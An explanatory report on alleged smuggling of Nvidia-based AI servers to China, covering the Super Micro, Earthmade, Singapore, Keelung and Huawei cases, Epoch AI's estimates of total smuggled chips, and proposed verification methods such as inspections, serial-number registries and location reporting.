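The largest case concerns servers from the Californian company Super Micro, which is not a defendant. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), prosecutors allege that a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China began around October 2023.

| Defendant | Role | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ting-Wei Sun | Contractor, alleged broker | Pleaded guilty to four counts |
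| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Co-founder of Super Micro | Pleaded not guilty |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Sales manager in Taiwan | At large |
| Shuwei Shao | Owner of several companies | Charged in December 2026; at large |

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, but both reports describe the same four counts, so they should be counted as one plea. The plea settles Sun's guilt on those counts but doesn't prove the case against the other defendants. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Sun has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask, so a court may hear much more evidence. Liaw is due in court in May 2027.

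The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers sold to one intermediary, called Company-1 in the indictment. Prosecutors expressly allege that $510 million of servers reached China, in April and May 2025. They also allege that the intermediary lacked the capacity to store or use what it bought and that "most" of its servers were diverted, which implies more than about $1.25 billion. Epoch AI's conversion for this case puts the full $2.5 billion at 141,000 H100-equivalents and the $510 million at about 29,000. Citing the larger figure as the amount shown to have reached China would overstate the express allegation almost fivefold.

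Public records could have shown parts of this. If data firms sold import declarations from the intermediary's country, a search for Super Micro's AI servers might have produced the intermediary's name and the size of its orders. An investigator could then have looked for the 80 to 110 megawatts of data-centre power that the servers needed. Super Micro's accounts would have helped little, because US accounting rules require a company to report a single customer only if it provides at least 10% of revenue, and don't require the customer's name.

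The dealers were visible too. Epoch AI notes that the Financial Times repeatedly mentioned Super Micro servers, particularly at Gate of the Era, in its July 2025 investigation of more than $1 billion in dealers' sales. If dealers resold the $510 million of servers at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, they would have received

$510 million × 1.5 = $765 million to $510 million × 2 = $1.02 billion.

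The two sources could therefore describe mostly the same machines, or different ones, since the newspaper also found Dell and Asus products. Serial numbers from the dealers' servers would have shown which was true and might have led to the intermediary months before the indictment. Without them, an outsider could have seen that a buyer in South-East Asia and the supply in China were both surprisingly large, but not the connection between them.

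Prosecutors allege that the group deceived inspectors from Super Micro's own compliance staff, who recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, and a US government officer that December. An outsider who learned of the August count would reasonably have treated it as strong evidence that the servers were where they should be. At $300,000 to $400,000 each, those servers would have been worth $630 million to $840 million.

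The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports the newest allegation, that Shao used his companies to hide orders placed for Megaspeed and customers in China. A search of import records for "Megaspeed" would have missed any order placed in another company's name. The $4.6 billion of imports that Bloomberg found may therefore leave out some of Megaspeed's purchases.

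### Earthmade, Singapore and Keelung

Earthmade Computer sold servers from the City of Industry, California. In the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), prosecutors accuse Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, of using false paperwork and third countries to send export-controlled servers to China. Officials announced the allegations on 1 October, the day of Lui's arrest.

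The clearest warning sign was a set of private payments. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies are normally paid to move servers and have no obvious reason to pay for them. Malaysian import records might have listed Earthmade as a sender, but a Californian dealer sending servers to Malaysia in 2024 would have looked like part of the data-centre boom.

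In Singapore, prosecutors charged a Chinese national in November 2026 over the purchase of 917 servers. Tom's Hardware called the servers "smuggled" in its headline, but in the article it described "questionable purchases" of machines that "may contain" Nvidia chips. The case would involve about 7,300 chips if every server held eight, but the headline is not enough evidence for the number of chips or for their arrival in China.

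The Taiwanese case gives separate figures for servers bought and servers delivered. Prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people on 24 August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China. That is 57%, or 592 of 1,040 chips. Counting all 130 servers as smuggled would overstate the alleged total by about three quarters. Deliveries are harder to isolate in the US cases, where public totals often combine purchases, shipments and deliveries.

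### The chip that a laboratory took apart

The Huawei case started with the chip itself. TechInsights (2025), which analyses electronics for paying customers, confirms that it examined the package and die of Huawei's Ascend 910B in 2024. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. In a teardown, engineers open the package, photograph the die and compare its structure with dies from known manufacturers.

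The analysis pointed to TSMC. The United States has restricted trade with Huawei since 2019, so the finding suggested a violation. The Japan Times (2024) reports that TechInsights told TSMC about its findings before publishing them, and that TSMC then notified the Commerce Department. The dies had reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. In *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), Banks writes that Huawei received millions of the dies and that BIS learned of the apparent violation only after TSMC reported it.

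The order of events is slightly less certain than that. SiliconANGLE's *TSMC notifies US of potential attempt to make Huawei chip* (2024) mentions an earlier press report that the Commerce Department was already investigating whether TSMC had made chips for Huawei. But TSMC had notified the department a couple of weeks before its warning became public in October 2024, so the warning could have prompted that investigation.

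One teardown can prove that a component is present, but investigators need the manufacturer's order records to learn how many others exist. Teardowns are less useful for smuggled Nvidia servers, because investigators can usually identify the chip from the label or software without cutting it open. They are most useful when one company's chip contains another company's silicon.

BIS has since tried to close this route. Under its November 2026 rule, chip makers can no longer rely on a customer's own description of a design's performance, according to Morales (2026) in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*.

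### Two estimates of the total

No list of cases gives the total amount smuggled, because some schemes remain undiscovered. In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to correct for this with two estimates of the total. One started from diversion cases outside China, and the other from the number of dealers inside China and how much each sold. Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and reach a user in China, so the two methods should give similar answers.

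| Estimate, H100-equivalents through 2025 | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From dealers | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement is encouraging but a weak test, because the two ranges are so wide that they would have overlapped even if their medians had been quite different. The methods also share some evidence, since five of the twelve diversion cases appear in the list of dealer evidence, though these five are small.

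The combined median is closer to the dealers' figure even though Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion cases. This happens because its simulation draws a possible value from each estimate and averages the two, and both estimates include a few very large values. For example, if each method could give 200,000, 500,000 or 1.6 million with equal probability, each would have a median of 500,000. The nine possible averages would have a median of 900,000, because a single high value is enough to pull an average up. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the methods' errors are largely independent.

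Other published estimates are similar, but they aren't independent either. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. That estimate extended Grunewald and Fist's figures for 2024. Epoch AI's dealer method also draws on those figures, so an error in them would affect all three estimates.

### How the detection rate drives the range

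The diversion estimate depends mostly on the detection rate, or the share of all diversion that has become publicly known. The calculation is roughly

total = alleged chips × share that really reached China / detection rate.

The allegations amount to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Taking the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the two largest cases leaves 106,000 for Super Micro and 56,000 for Megaspeed, and the other cases add about 30,000. Reducing the sum by a fifth for inaccurate reports gives about 153,000. Dividing by different detection rates then gives:

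| Detection rate | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Varying this one assumption from 10% to 80% nearly reproduces the range of the diversion estimate, from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI gives the upper limit as 80% in its main text but 60% in a footnote, and that discrepancy alone changes the low end by a third.

The middle value of about 25% comes from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, not on chip smuggling. Epoch AI argues that detection is easier than stopping each shipment, because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can uncover earlier shipments. This seems right for companies with bank accounts and invoices. But tax authorities receive a return from almost everyone they might audit, while BIS has no list of who holds each chip, so the true rate for chips could well be lower.

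A newly discovered case doesn't necessarily raise the estimated total of diverted chips. The April estimate already allowed for undiscovered schemes, and Earthmade was one of them, so its discovery could mean that the detection rate has risen and the total is unchanged. At the price of one alleged Earthmade order (27 servers for $7.6 million), $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or roughly 8,500 chips if all were eight-chip H100 servers. If the detection rate were kept at 25%, adding these chips to the known cases would raise the estimate by as much as 34,000.

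Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and Super Micro's intermediary as separate, but prosecutors allege in the new indictment that some of the diverted servers were for Megaspeed, so the calculation may count some chips twice. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were among the Super Micro servers, the result at a 25% detection rate would fall from about 610,000 to 435,000. The real overlap is probably smaller, since the missing chips came from imports recorded under Megaspeed's own name.

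A sample of smuggled chips in China would give a much better estimate of the detection rate. If investigators recorded the serial numbers of 1,000 smuggled chips and could trace 250 to schemes that were already public, the detection rate would be about 25%. The sample would have to come from many dealers and users, because a single large dealer might get everything from one scheme.

### Inspections, serial numbers and location reports

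BIS already has more leads than it can follow. CSIS found in 2022 that BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Excel but identified more suspicious companies than the staff could inspect. Better open-source work would add more leads, so its value depends partly on whether someone checks the hardware.

Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, proposes private auditors accredited by BIS. The proposal estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months, if larger sites get more visits. If a chip has the same chance of being checked each month, that chance has to be

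1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%.

Seventy visits would therefore have to cover sites with about 390,000 chips, an average of 5,600 per visit. This is feasible if most chips are in large data centres, but not if smugglers divide them among small ones.

The expected cost of inspections is $2.5 million a year per million chips. With 840 inspections a year, that is about $3,000 each, which seems low for a visit to a foreign data centre, although the proposal calls it an upper bound. Even if inspections cost ten times as much, they would come to only 0.05% of the chips' price. Staffing is a bigger obstacle for BIS, which makes about 1,500 checks a year for all controlled goods and has one officer for South-East Asia and Australasia.

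The 95% figure also depends on inspectors recognising diversion when they visit. If deception worked half the time, independently at each visit, the chance of detection over six months would fall to 73%. If the same trick worked every time, more visits would not help.

Inspectors also need an up-to-date list of serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that BIS's records show what exporters shipped, not what is at a site today. They propose a central registry of chips and owners. BIS could then pick a serial number at random and ask the owner to send that chip to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline would make it hard to retrieve a chip from China in time, but staff would still have to check that the returned chip was genuine.

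Location reporting checks where chips are without a visit. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times its signed reply. A round trip through optical fibre takes about 10 microseconds per kilometre of distance, so a reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 200 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore.

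A slow reply is harder to interpret because ordinary network delays can cause it. If the checker accepts slow replies to avoid accusing honest owners, a chip can be farther away without being detected. In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) simulated replies over standard 5G and found that honest ones varied by about 39 milliseconds, enough to hide roughly 3,900 kilometres of extra cable. Their proposed radio system reduced the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres, but would require new hardware in the chip's package.

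| Check | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random inspection | Whether machines are at a site that day | Deception, and movement afterwards |
| Serial-number registry | Which machines should be there | False or outdated entries |
| Random return request | Whether the owner can produce a particular chip | Substituted chips |
| Location report | Roughly where a running chip is | Says nothing about a chip that is switched off |

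The last weakness matters for the Super Micro case because the servers shown to the US officer were supposedly in storage, so a lack of location reports would have been consistent with that story. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using location reports continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong, which for stored chips could be a long gap in reports.

Random checks could reduce the uncertainty in the national estimates. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled to China make up about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of roughly 1.3% to 7%. If a registry existed and BIS asked owners to account for 1,000 randomly chosen chips, about 30 should be missing if the median is right, 13 if the low end is right and 70 if the high end is right. If 30 were missing, that would suggest a true share of about 2% to 4%. Some missing chips would be broken, lost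 or in a country other than China, but the estimate would no longer depend on a detection rate taken from tax evasion.
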